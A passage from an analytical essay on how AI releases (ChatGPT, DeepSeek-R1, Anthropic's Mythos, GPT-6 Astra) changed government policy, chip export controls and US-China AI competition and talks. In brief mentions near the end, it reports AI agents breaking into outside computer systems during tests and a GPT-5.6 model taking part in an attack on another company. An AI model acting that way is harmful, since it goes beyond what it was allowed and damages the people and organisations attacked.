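| United Arab Emirates | Guide to using generative AI, April 2023 | $300 million for open models, February 2024 | Abu Dhabi's AI council, January 2024 |

Most of these sums are announcements covering several years, and some include money that governments had already planned to spend.

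### China's cities moved first

City officials in China committed themselves before national leaders did. On 14 February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release, *Large models benchmarking ChatGPT to be built* (Yang, 2023) reported that the city of Beijing would support leading companies in building models to match it. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, first discussed ChatGPT in public ten days later, according to Pandaily's *Science and Technology Minister in China Talks about ChatGPT*. Chen's *For the Chinese government, ChatGPT may be an advance* reported that he called it "very hot indeed" but dwelt on ethics. In March he said China had a lot of work to do to match ChatGPT, comparing the task to football, where dribbling and shooting are simple enough but it is hard to be as good as Lionel Messi.

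On 28 April the Politburo, the 24 officials who lead the Communist Party, said that China should attach importance to "general artificial intelligence", build an ecosystem for innovation and guard against the risks. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* identifies this as the first time the Politburo had promoted general AI. The State Council's 2017 plan hardly mentions it.

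It was one sentence in a statement about the economy, straight after a passage on electric cars and charging stations. The Chinese term is also ambiguous. It can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work, or just AI with many uses. The term was not new to officials either. Irene and Westgarth mention in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* that Beijing's city government had been funding an "AGI Innovation Park" since 2021.

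The Politburo did not name ChatGPT, but a vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, suggested in a speech that summer that it would bring a "new industrial revolution". The Washington think tank CSIS covers the speech in *Wu Zhaohui, Member of the Party Group and Vice Minister*. Wu was speaking at an AI conference, after the policy had changed, but the speech is still one of the clearer cases of a Chinese official treating ChatGPT itself as a turning point.

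Within weeks of the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government published two plans for general AI. According to Heide, officials wanted to pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a city supercomputing centre, subsidise it, and give priority to teams building large models. They called the need for computing "urgent" and planned to draw on neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. They also wanted to open more of the city's data for training. Jin reported in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (2023) that Shanghai and Shenzhen also had programmes by early June.

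The first definite sums were small. Beijing's opening subsidies, just over 40 million yuan, would have paid for about as much computing as it took to train GPT-3 once. Shanghai offered to cover up to 30% of a company's spending on computing, capped at 5 million yuan, according to China Daily's *Country to boost policies, develop national standards for LLM technology* (2023). Shenzhen's AI fund, described in Li and Zhuo's *Shenzhen Racing into the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was to hold 100 billion yuan, about 2,500 times Beijing's first subsidies. But we can't tell from an investment fund's announced size how much it will invest, when, or in what.

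Some officials did talk about a race with the United States. Yu Linwei, the deputy head of a Shanghai district, warned in July 2023 that if China failed to build its own general-purpose language model within six months, it might lose sight of even the "taillights" of the American car. Shanghai was competing for AI companies, so the urgency also suited his district.

### China's rules got looser

The national government's first formal step was to regulate. On 11 April, 17 days before the Politburo's statement, the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures or other content). Companies would have had to verify that their models' output and training data were true and accurate, which nobody could do for a model trained on billions of web pages.

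The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August. Developers now had to take "effective measures" to make their training data more accurate, rather than guarantee that it was true. The government exempted research and any system not offered to the public in mainland China. It promised to give development and security equal weight, and encouraged companies to work on their own algorithms and chips.

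Companies still had to meet security requirements. They had to prevent their models from producing content that threatened the socialist system. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, they also had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

Three months from draft to final rules was unusually quick, as The China Project noted in *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, the internet regulator had a less prominent role in the final version, which six other agencies joined in issuing. This may help explain the change of tone, since the six included the ministries for economic planning, science and industry, all of which had reasons to want Chinese chatbots to succeed.

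ChatGPT may not have been the main reason for the softer line. Jia and Wang point out in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (2023) that the Chinese government published the rules a day after Premier Li Qiang encouraged the big technology companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a two-year crackdown on those companies ended in late 2022, and officials then loosened restrictions to boost economic growth. A government worried about a weak economy might have treated AI companies more gently in 2023 even without ChatGPT.

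### Britain and the middle powers

The British government announced £900 million for a supercomputer and a shared pool of AI computing in its March 2023 budget, 105 days after ChatGPT's release. That is too soon for a project of this size to have begun in response to ChatGPT. Ministers had commissioned an independent review of the country's computing in mid-2022, and the reviewers recommended both parts of the scheme shortly before the budget. ChatGPT may have helped the science minister win the argument with the Treasury.

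The Foundation Model Taskforce is more likely to have been a direct response to ChatGPT. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Ministers gave the taskforce £100 million in April 2023 to bring the latest models into public services and help British companies grow. GZERO Media reported in *What country will win the AI race?* that its head, the investor Ian Hogarth, regretted that Europe had sold promising companies such as DeepMind to American buyers. But by November the government had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests other people's models for dangerous abilities. Much of the money announced to help Britain compete therefore went to safety research. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including the supercomputer, because its predecessor had not budgeted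 for them. It revived the supercomputer the following year.

In France, President Macron announced €500 million for AI centres in June 2023, and that September his prime minister appointed a committee on generative AI. The committee later recommended public spending of about €5 billion a year for five years. But France had already begun a €2.2 billion second phase of its 2018 AI strategy in 2021.

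Japan moved faster. Prime Minister Kishida met Altman on 10 April 2023, and a new AI Strategy Council held its first meeting a month later. In June the industry ministry offered the cloud company Sakura Internet up to ¥6.8 billion towards computers for generative AI. The ministry's power to do this came from an economic security law that parliament had passed in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released.

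India's government did very little at first. Its technology ministry told parliament in April 2023 that it had no plans for a law to regulate the growth of AI. Eleven months later the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, which was to provide Indian companies and researchers with at least 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train large models. By then ministers had the example of other countries' programmes as well as ChatGPT.

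The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017. In April 2022, a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Noor, an Arabic language model with 10 billion parameters. In 2023, the institute released Falcon, which had 40 billion parameters and competed with the best open models of the time. Falcon attracted far more attention than Noor, but the institute was building language models before most people had heard of them.

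### Washington's measures against rivals

The first new US government funding for AI after ChatGPT's release was $140 million for seven research institutes in May 2023, which extended a programme that began in 2020. The more important decisions came in October 2023 and had very different purposes.

| Measure | Aimed at rivals | Aimed at safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 17 October 2023 | Tighter limits on sales to China; licences for more than 40 other countries | Nothing directly |
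| Executive order on AI, 30 October 2023 | Reports on foreigners who train powerful models on American cloud computers; easier visas for AI experts | Reports on the largest models and their safety tests; testing standards; labels for AI-made content |
| National security memorandum, 24 October 2024 | Protection of AI companies from spies; faster construction of computing and power supply; faster use of AI by security agencies | Government testing of new models; limits on the agencies' own use of AI |

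The chip controls closed a gap in the October 2022 rules, which required sellers to get a licence for a chip only if it reached two limits, one on computing power and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Officials measured computing power by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it processed. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. It could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second, which met the second limit.

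Nvidia responded with the A800, a chip for China that had the same computing score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It was legal and good enough to train large models. In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped considering data speed, which brought the A800 under the controls. It also added a test based on computing power per square millimetre, to stop companies getting round the rules by selling many smaller chips instead of one big one. Companies with headquarters in China now needed a licence even for chips they used elsewhere. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates, where Abu Dhabi was trying to build its own models, also needed one.

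Nvidia announced the A800 chip in early November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so the US government had a reason to close the gap in its export controls even without ChatGPT. Officials had also expected to update the controls regularly. ChatGPT made the gap more worrying because it showed the public what companies could do with thousands of such chips. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the controls were meant to limit China's access to chips that could fuel breakthroughs in AI, particularly for military use.

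President Biden's executive order was mostly about safety at home. Under a law from the Korean War, he required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. That threshold was about 300 times the computing OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and probably more than any company had used for a single model by then. Other parts of the order dealt with fraud, discrimination and jobs. Biden also ordered a pilot of a national pool of computing for researchers. A government task force had been designing that pool since 2021 and had recommended $2.6 billion for it in January 2023.

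The order's clearest measure against rivals concerned cloud computing. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them over the internet from an American company. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

The order also called for the national security memorandum, which followed a year later. In it, Biden's officials warned that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors if it used AI too slowly. They told intelligence agencies to help protect American AI companies from foreign spies, and they made the new AI Safety Institute the companies' main contact for testing whether a model could help people make weapons or attack computer networks. A separate framework barred agencies from some uses of AI, such as letting it replace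 human judgement in a decision to fire nuclear weapons.

ChatGPT probably changed how senior American officials thought about the rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that key members of the administration grew much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. They came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it could gain a lasting advantage. For anyone who believes this, a rival's lead of a few months is a matter of national survival. The article criticises this view and discloses that its own funder also backed some of the organisations that spread the view.

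### What was already under way

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to China from the publication of China's plan in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. By the time ChatGPT was released, the two governments were already rivals with their own strategies, and the United States had imposed the first broad chip controls, its main tool in the rivalry.

China had made AI a priority again by December 2022. Gordon notes that at an annual conference that month, policymakers included AI in their economic priorities for 2023. The conference took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot probably did not prompt that decision.

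Companies also reacted before ministries did. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023. In the same week, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, NetEase and JD.com revealed plans for services like ChatGPT, as Nikkei Asia reported in *ChatGPT rush kicks US-China AI race into higher gear*. These announcements came before Beijing's promise and Wang's first comment. Market analyst Dan Ives spoke of an arms race here too, but said only that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had "accelerated" it.

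The companies did not need government orders to compete. Gordon (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up* that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised China's technology giants, which had invested heavily in AI for a decade. They stood to lose customers, investors and reputation. City officials offered them computing power that summer, months after the companies had joined the contest.

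Much of what governments did first was regulate AI, which fits poorly with the idea that ChatGPT started a race. On the day of Wang's first comment, Bloomberg's *China Prepares to Police AI as ChatGPT Frenzy Spreads* (2023) described plans for rules on AI across several industries. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April. The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, and parliamentarians added rules for foundation models. In November 2023, the United States and China both signed a British-drafted declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Bletchley Park.

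But a government can regulate an industry and promote it at the same time, as China did in its July rules. A government that limits what chatbots can say may still care a lot about who builds the best one.

### Was there another runner?

In the summer of 2023, American business leaders used China as an argument against regulation. Altman told the Senate that the danger of slowing American industry was that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied that the Chinese threat in large language models was much weaker than Washington imagined.

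Chinese researchers had told Toner and her colleagues that their country's models were two or three years behind the best American ones, perhaps more. Chinese laboratories relied on reproducing and adjusting foreign research, so she and her colleagues expected them to slow down if progress elsewhere slowed. Baidu showed only recorded examples when it launched Ernie Bot, China's best-known reply to ChatGPT, and early users found that the chatbot struggled with basic arithmetic. China also depended on American chips, as Ding and Xiao had found in their study of Chinese models.

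Censorship made things worse. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models were not even allowed to count to ten, because that would include eight and nine, a reference to the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Developers had only crude ways to keep a model off forbidden subjects, so making a chatbot safer also made it less useful.

Events soon weakened part of the argument. Toner and her colleagues had cited the April draft rules as a serious obstacle for Chinese companies, but the government dropped or softened several of the toughest provisions a few weeks after the article appeared. Williams, writing in 2025, argues that the story of American leadership collapsed that January, about nineteen months after the article, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. But he agrees with Toner and her colleagues about the chips,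 and quotes DeepSeek's chief executive saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Toner and her colleagues argued that China was far behind, but a large gap would not rule out a race. In Huntington's account of arms races, the challenger is usually the weaker side. If they were right about 2023, Washington was reacting to an exaggerated picture of China's abilities, as it had with Soviet bombers in the 1950s, but its policies were still real. The gap also gave Chinese officials a reason to spend more.

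### Before and after November 2022

Stanford University's yearly *AI Index* counts how often legislatures around the world mention AI. Between 2016 and 2022, mentions grew to about 6.5 times their earlier level, an average increase of roughly 37% a year. They then rose by 74%, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. Growth slowed to 21% in 2024, though that count covered a different set of countries.

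Members of the United States Congress proposed 88 bills on AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023. But countries in the survey passed one law that mentioned AI in 2016, 37 in 2022 and, according to the next edition, 28 in 2023. Parliaments take years to pass most laws, so the 2023 figure is too early to show much of ChatGPT's effect, though it does show that lawmakers were working on AI before the chatbot's release.

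These figures fit well with the idea that ChatGPT was an accelerant. Attention to AI was already growing quickly, and it grew about twice as fast for a year after ChatGPT. But the figures cover all talk about AI, so a speech about students cheating on essays counts as much as one about China.

Public computing budgets would be better evidence, but the announced figures cover different periods and include different things. Britain and the United States had plans for shared AI computing before ChatGPT, but most of the money came or was promised afterwards. India had a national AI strategy from 2018 but no computing programme on the scale of the one it approved in 2024.

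### Large models and computing power

National AI competition was already at least five years old when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so ChatGPT did not start it. ChatGPT is a much more plausible reason for governments beginning to compete over large models. Within about five and a half months of its release, the Chinese leadership had begun promoting general AI, Britain had created a taskforce for foundation models and Japan had created an AI Strategy Council. A government can prepare a statement or a small committee in that time, so the short interval does not weaken the case for ChatGPT's influence here, although it does for Britain's supercomputer. Officials and ministers in all three countries were also discussing ChatGPT by name.

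ChatGPT's effect is harder to separate from that of the American chip controls, which came less than two months earlier. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe the two as "dual shocks" for China's AI developers. When Beijing's officials called computing power urgent in May 2023, they may have been thinking of the chip controls, of how much computing power large models need, or of both.

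Comparison with other countries helps a little. Britain, France, Japan and India could buy all the American chips they could afford in 2022 and 2023, and their governments still decided to pay for more computing. The export controls can't explain those decisions, but the success of ChatGPT, which needed thousands of chips, can. It probably had a similar effect in China, where the controls then made computing scarcer than in any of those four countries.

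Before ChatGPT, American officials had already identified computing power as the resource to deny China. The release made their fears about what China might do with it more specific, and gave other governments a reason to want computing power too. In that sense, ChatGPT shifted an existing competition towards large models and the chips they require. It may have triggered some policies, such as the British taskforce and Beijing's programme for rival models, and accelerated many others.

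The two main rivals had different goals, however. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI programme since then, does not mention AGI. Like Internet Plus in 2015, it aims to get a technology used across industry. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, sees little change in what the Party wants from AI compared with six years earlier.

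The Politburo was also in less of a hurry than its April 2023 statement might suggest. It regularly holds study sessions on subjects its members consider important, and it held one on AI in 2018. The next one on AI was on 25 April 2025, almost two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi Jinping told the members that China should rely on itself and direct its AI strongly towards practical applications.

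## How does a company's release change what governments do?

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model named R1. AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT had all come from American-owned companies, but R1 came from the country that the US government already saw as its main rival in AI. That makes it a good case for studying how a product changes policy.

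### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funds it with profits from his hedge fund. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. R1 scored 79.8% on a hard American mathematics competition for school pupils, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, which had introduced this kind of model a few months earlier. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1. Anyone could also download and modify R1 for free.

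The reported cost of training caused even more excitement. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed, like the A800, to comply with the October 2022 controls. The $5.6 million excluded salaries and earlier experiments, but many people took it for the full cost of catching up with OpenAI.

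On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss by any company in American stock market history. Investors feared that if good models needed so little computing, Nvidia would sell fewer chips. By then R1 had been public for a week and V3 for a month, so the crash marks when investors noticed DeepSeek, some time after specialists had.

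The day before the crash, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". His firm invested in AI companies, and he had been making a similar argument before R1. In a 2023 essay quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), he called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". On the day of the crash, Trump said R1 should be "a wake-up call for our industries". He was speaking about business, and he added that a cheaper way of building AI was good news for American companies too.

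### What followed in Washington and Beijing

The table applies the trigger tests to the main American measures of the period.

| Measure | Date | Before R1 | Likely role of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme | November 2024 | Already published | None |
| Stargate, a private data-centre project of up to $500 billion | 21 January 2025 | First site under construction since 2024 | None |
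| Order to write an AI Action Plan | 23 January 2025 | Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order | None visible |
| Bans on DeepSeek's app on official devices | From late January 2025 | Similar bans on TikTok | Trigger |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025 | Under discussion since Biden's presidency | Accelerant |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Ordered before the crash | Accelerant for some parts |

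The most dramatic proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Two months before R1's release, it recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress did not create one, even after the panic over DeepSeek. In November 2025 Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

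Trump ordered the AI Action Plan three days after R1's release and four days before the crash, and gave his officials 180 days to write it. *Winning the Race*, published on 23 July 2025, called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". It proposed removing rules that slow companies down, speeding up permits for data centres and power lines, and selling American AI to allies while denying rivals the best chips. Officials would probably have proposed most of this without R1. R1 is most likely to have influenced the passage urging American companies to release open models, partly so that the rest of the world will build on them. In 2024, Commerce Department officials had already advised against restricting open models, but after R1 they could also point to a Chinese competitor that was giving its model away.

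China's AI Plus policy also began before R1. Premier Li Qiang announced it in his annual report in March 2024, and the State Council issued detailed guidelines in August 2025. The planners want AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach more than 70% penetration in priority areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The state also set up a 60 billion yuan fund for the AI industry on 17 January 2025, three days before R1's release.

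Liang attended a meeting with the premier on the day of R1's release, so Chinese officials had noticed DeepSeek before American investors did. R1 made AI Plus easier to carry out, because local governments could install a capable Chinese model without paying for it. In February, the Futian district of Shenzhen began using 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek for its paperwork.

### Five routes from a product to a policy

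Officials sometimes learn what is possible from a company's release. Someone in government tests the system or gets a briefing, and officials revise their estimate of what a rival or a criminal could soon do. They then look for a policy that fits the new estimate.

This seems to have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest banks to Washington to warn them about it, according to Fox News' *Bessent, Powell summon Wall Street CEOs for emergency meeting*. Bessent and Powell must have known about the model beforehand, and a source close to Anthropic told Fox News that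 the company had briefed senior officials.

The best evidence of learning would be two official estimates of the danger, one before the briefing and one after. The public evidence is weaker. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, relies on unnamed people who followed the talks. They said banks had long worried about an attack on the systems that move money between them and had worked with the Treasury for years on alternatives, but Mythos made the danger look much closer.

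A release can also revive a stalled proposal by drawing public attention to a problem that the proposal's supporters say it would solve, as with Kingdon's focusing events. The licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 is a good example. Officials under Biden had discussed restricting the H20, the best AI chip Nvidia could still sell in China without a licence. Ten days after R1's release, the leaders of the House committee on China asked the White House to consider restricting the chip, and the Commerce Department imposed the requirement in April.

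To find evidence of this route, a historian would look for a draft written before the release whose contents stayed the same while the reasons given for it changed, as happened with DARPA's computing programme in the 1980s. The opportunity a release creates may be brief. In July 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and by November 2026 Chinese buyers could get the stronger H200 under licence, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

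Companies can themselves draw the government's attention to a foreign rival, arguing that a rule or a lack of support will let the rival win. Officials who already fear that rival may grant what the companies ask. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting comments for the Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). OpenAI also used the race to argue against restrictions on training models with copyrighted material.

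One way to test a company's influence is to compare its requests with the final policy. The Action Plan favoured light regulation, as OpenAI wanted, but Trump had promised to remove "barriers" to AI before OpenAI sent its comments, so the match is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence. Much better evidence would be a request that officials had first rejected and later adopted in the company's own words.

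Governments also copy each other. When one government acts, others can see that the measure is feasible and how it was worded, and their own ministers have to explain why they haven't done the same. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app on 30 January 2025. Within about a week, Taiwan, Australia and several South Korean ministries had barred it from official devices. Australia used the same kind of security order it had used for TikTok in 2023, when it followed its closest allies.

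Borrowed wording, or officials citing a foreign ban, would be good evidence that one government copied another. The dates alone are weak evidence, because all these governments were also reacting to R1, and Taiwan already had reason to distrust Chinese software without Italy's example. Timing can also suggest copying where there was none. China published a plan for the global governance of AI three days after the American Action Plan, but its officials could not have written it in that time, and they presented it at an annual conference in Shanghai.

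Finally, agencies buy the product. A few offices try it, their staff come to rely on it, and the cost becomes part of the next budget. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. According to Financial Express' *US Banks urged to test Anthropic Claude Mythos by Trump administration*, Anthropic's Claude became the first leading model on the military's classified networks, where it helped with intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Early in 2026 the two sides had a dispute because Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, but it evidently still wanted such models, since OpenAI and xAI quickly won contracts of their own.

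Government purchasing is the easiest route to document because contracts and budget requests have dates. But a purchase counts as part of a race only if a document shows that a rival's forces were the reason for it.

### China as an argument against rules

The company route has attracted the most criticism. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline from a research group critical of large technology companies, collects statements about the race from November 2017 to September 2023. It starts with a prediction by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that China would catch up by 2020 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Nine months later, Congress created the AI commission he later chaired.

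Many of the statements come from people arguing against a particular rule. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned that privacy rights could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2019 his colleague Sheryl Sandberg argued against breaking up big companies on the grounds that China would not break up its own. In September 2021 twelve former security officials wrote that new antitrust laws would help China, and within a week their ties to the technology industry became public. In April 2023 opponents of a pause in AI development made the same argument.

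Most of these statements came before ChatGPT, and none depended on a new product. Schmidt's speech came four months after China's 2017 AI plan, which may have prompted it. A release like R1 mainly gives companies a new example for an argument they already make.

The timeline is less useful as evidence of influence. Its compilers looked for race rhetoric and give no comparable list of times when companies asked for something without mentioning China. They also include chip export restrictions and warnings from the director of the FBI, which show officials' views more than companies'. They don't check whether any bill failed because of what an executive said about China.

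Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, focuses more on whether the argument is sound. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and he disputes each of the three assumptions it depends on.

- The winner's lead will last. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, a period that included R1's release. He thinks it makes no sense to give up lasting protections for a lead of a few months.
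- Rules slow companies down a great deal. He argues that clear rules often help them, because investors dislike uncertainty about who will pay for accidents. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental rules, though, and may not carry over to AI.
- Speed adds more to national security than weaker oversight takes away. Abiri thinks that unregulated companies would make it easier for hostile states and terrorists to get dangerous tools, including help with biological weapons.

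Abiri's point about the short lead could support the opposite conclusion. A government that is only months ahead may feel that it must not delay, or may decide to guard its companies' models more closely. Abiri is arguing about whether a race without rules is wise, and officials may disagree with him without having been misled.

The argument that America is in a race with China does not always persuade legislators. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI, and its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

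Defenders of American policy can reply that officials had security reasons of their own. Washington had restricted chip sales to Chinese supercomputing centres since 2015, two years before AI Now's first entry. Nvidia opposed the later chip controls, and it expected the H20 restriction alone to cost it $5.5 billion in one quarter. It is hard to see why technology companies would have included that restriction if they had been writing Washington's China policy.

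Nvidia also cited the Chinese threat, but argued for selling China more chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Because companies disagreed about what the race required, officials could choose the argument that suited them. Companies probably have most influence when they want something officials already want for security reasons, such as faster permits for data centres. American policy on chip sales, where company interests and security aims conflict, changed direction several times between 2022 and 2026.

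### Mythos, Astra and an American brake

R1 led American officials to talk about winning. When Anthropic announced Mythos fifteen months later, they mostly tried to control who could use it.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a version for consumers, and both went offline while Anthropic negotiated. Biden's officials had already issued a rule controlling exports of models in January 2025, but Trump's officials withdrew it that May. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* that late in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that safeguards were now adequate and let companies and government agencies use Mythos.

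Bessent also helped shape an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of advanced models. Mueller credits him with moving the administration away from its hands-off approach. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) cites unnamed officials who also say Mythos set off several days of alarm in the administration. These are second-hand accounts from people with an interest in appearing alert, but they fit the dates. Mythos probably accelerated the Treasury's worries about banks and triggered the controls on the model itself.

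The government was not well prepared for this work. At least three months after the April emergency meeting, the Federal Reserve still lacked access to the model it had warned the banks about, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, at first only to selected organisations. The release followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Astra went through the voluntary review, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that officials had not asked for any changes to the company's safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Altman is not a neutral source, and the lack of requested changes may mean either that the measures were good or that the review was weak.

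At the end of that month, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it is better evidence of what worries the companies and the president than of what they will do.

The government kept buying AI despite this. In August 2026, federal agencies gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through a version of ChatGPT approved for government work, weeks after one of those models had taken part in an attack on another company (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). American officials also kept competing with China. Bessent said in June that he wanted a balance between innovation and safety "to make sure that we can maintain our lead".

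### The talks with China

In September 2026 Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions of the agreement, which are almost identical except for the name of the talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

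Paul Triolo, one of the analysts of China's 2017 plan, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the US and China could use such a channel, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other, and would probably have to assign technical staff. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely reason to use the channel.

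In November, Bessent still described the channel as one the two countries were establishing. He also expected them to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself.

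That promise could be important, but none of the written statements issued after the meeting include it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of armed forces. By late November, the dialogue had produced an unfinished warning channel and an unwritten understanding. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

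Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Bessent's Treasury wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so the department leading the talks was also tightening the restrictions. Two Chinese ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead.

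Only circumstantial evidence suggests that Mythos and the summer's security incidents led to the talks. American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, two months before R1, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes the 2026 dialogue as part of a wider deal that included $30 billion in tariff cuts. Both presidents also wanted their summit to look productive. The incidents probably made AI risk an easier subject to agree on and gave the negotiators a specific danger to discuss.

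### Why some releases lead to restraint

Washington responded differently to R1 and Mythos partly because of who owned them. It could restrain Anthropic through its own laws but had no such power over DeepSeek, whose model was already on computers around the world. It could only ban the app from official devices, restrict chips or try to stay ahead.

The type of ability also mattered. R1 showed that a rival was closer than many Americans had thought. The immediate fear about Mythos was that someone would use such a model against American banks. A simple game shows why this difference could affect a government's decision to race.

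Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each get 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2 points each instead of 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because racing is dangerous even for the winner, who might lose control of its own systems or provoke a preventive war. They intend the points only as a ranking, but treating them as real values makes the effect of danger easy to see. Suppose racing costs any country that does it d points. Racing alone is now worth 4 − d, and racing together is worth 2 − d. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 3p points from holding back. From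 racing it can expect

(4 − d)p + (2 − d)(1 − p) = 2 − d + 2p.

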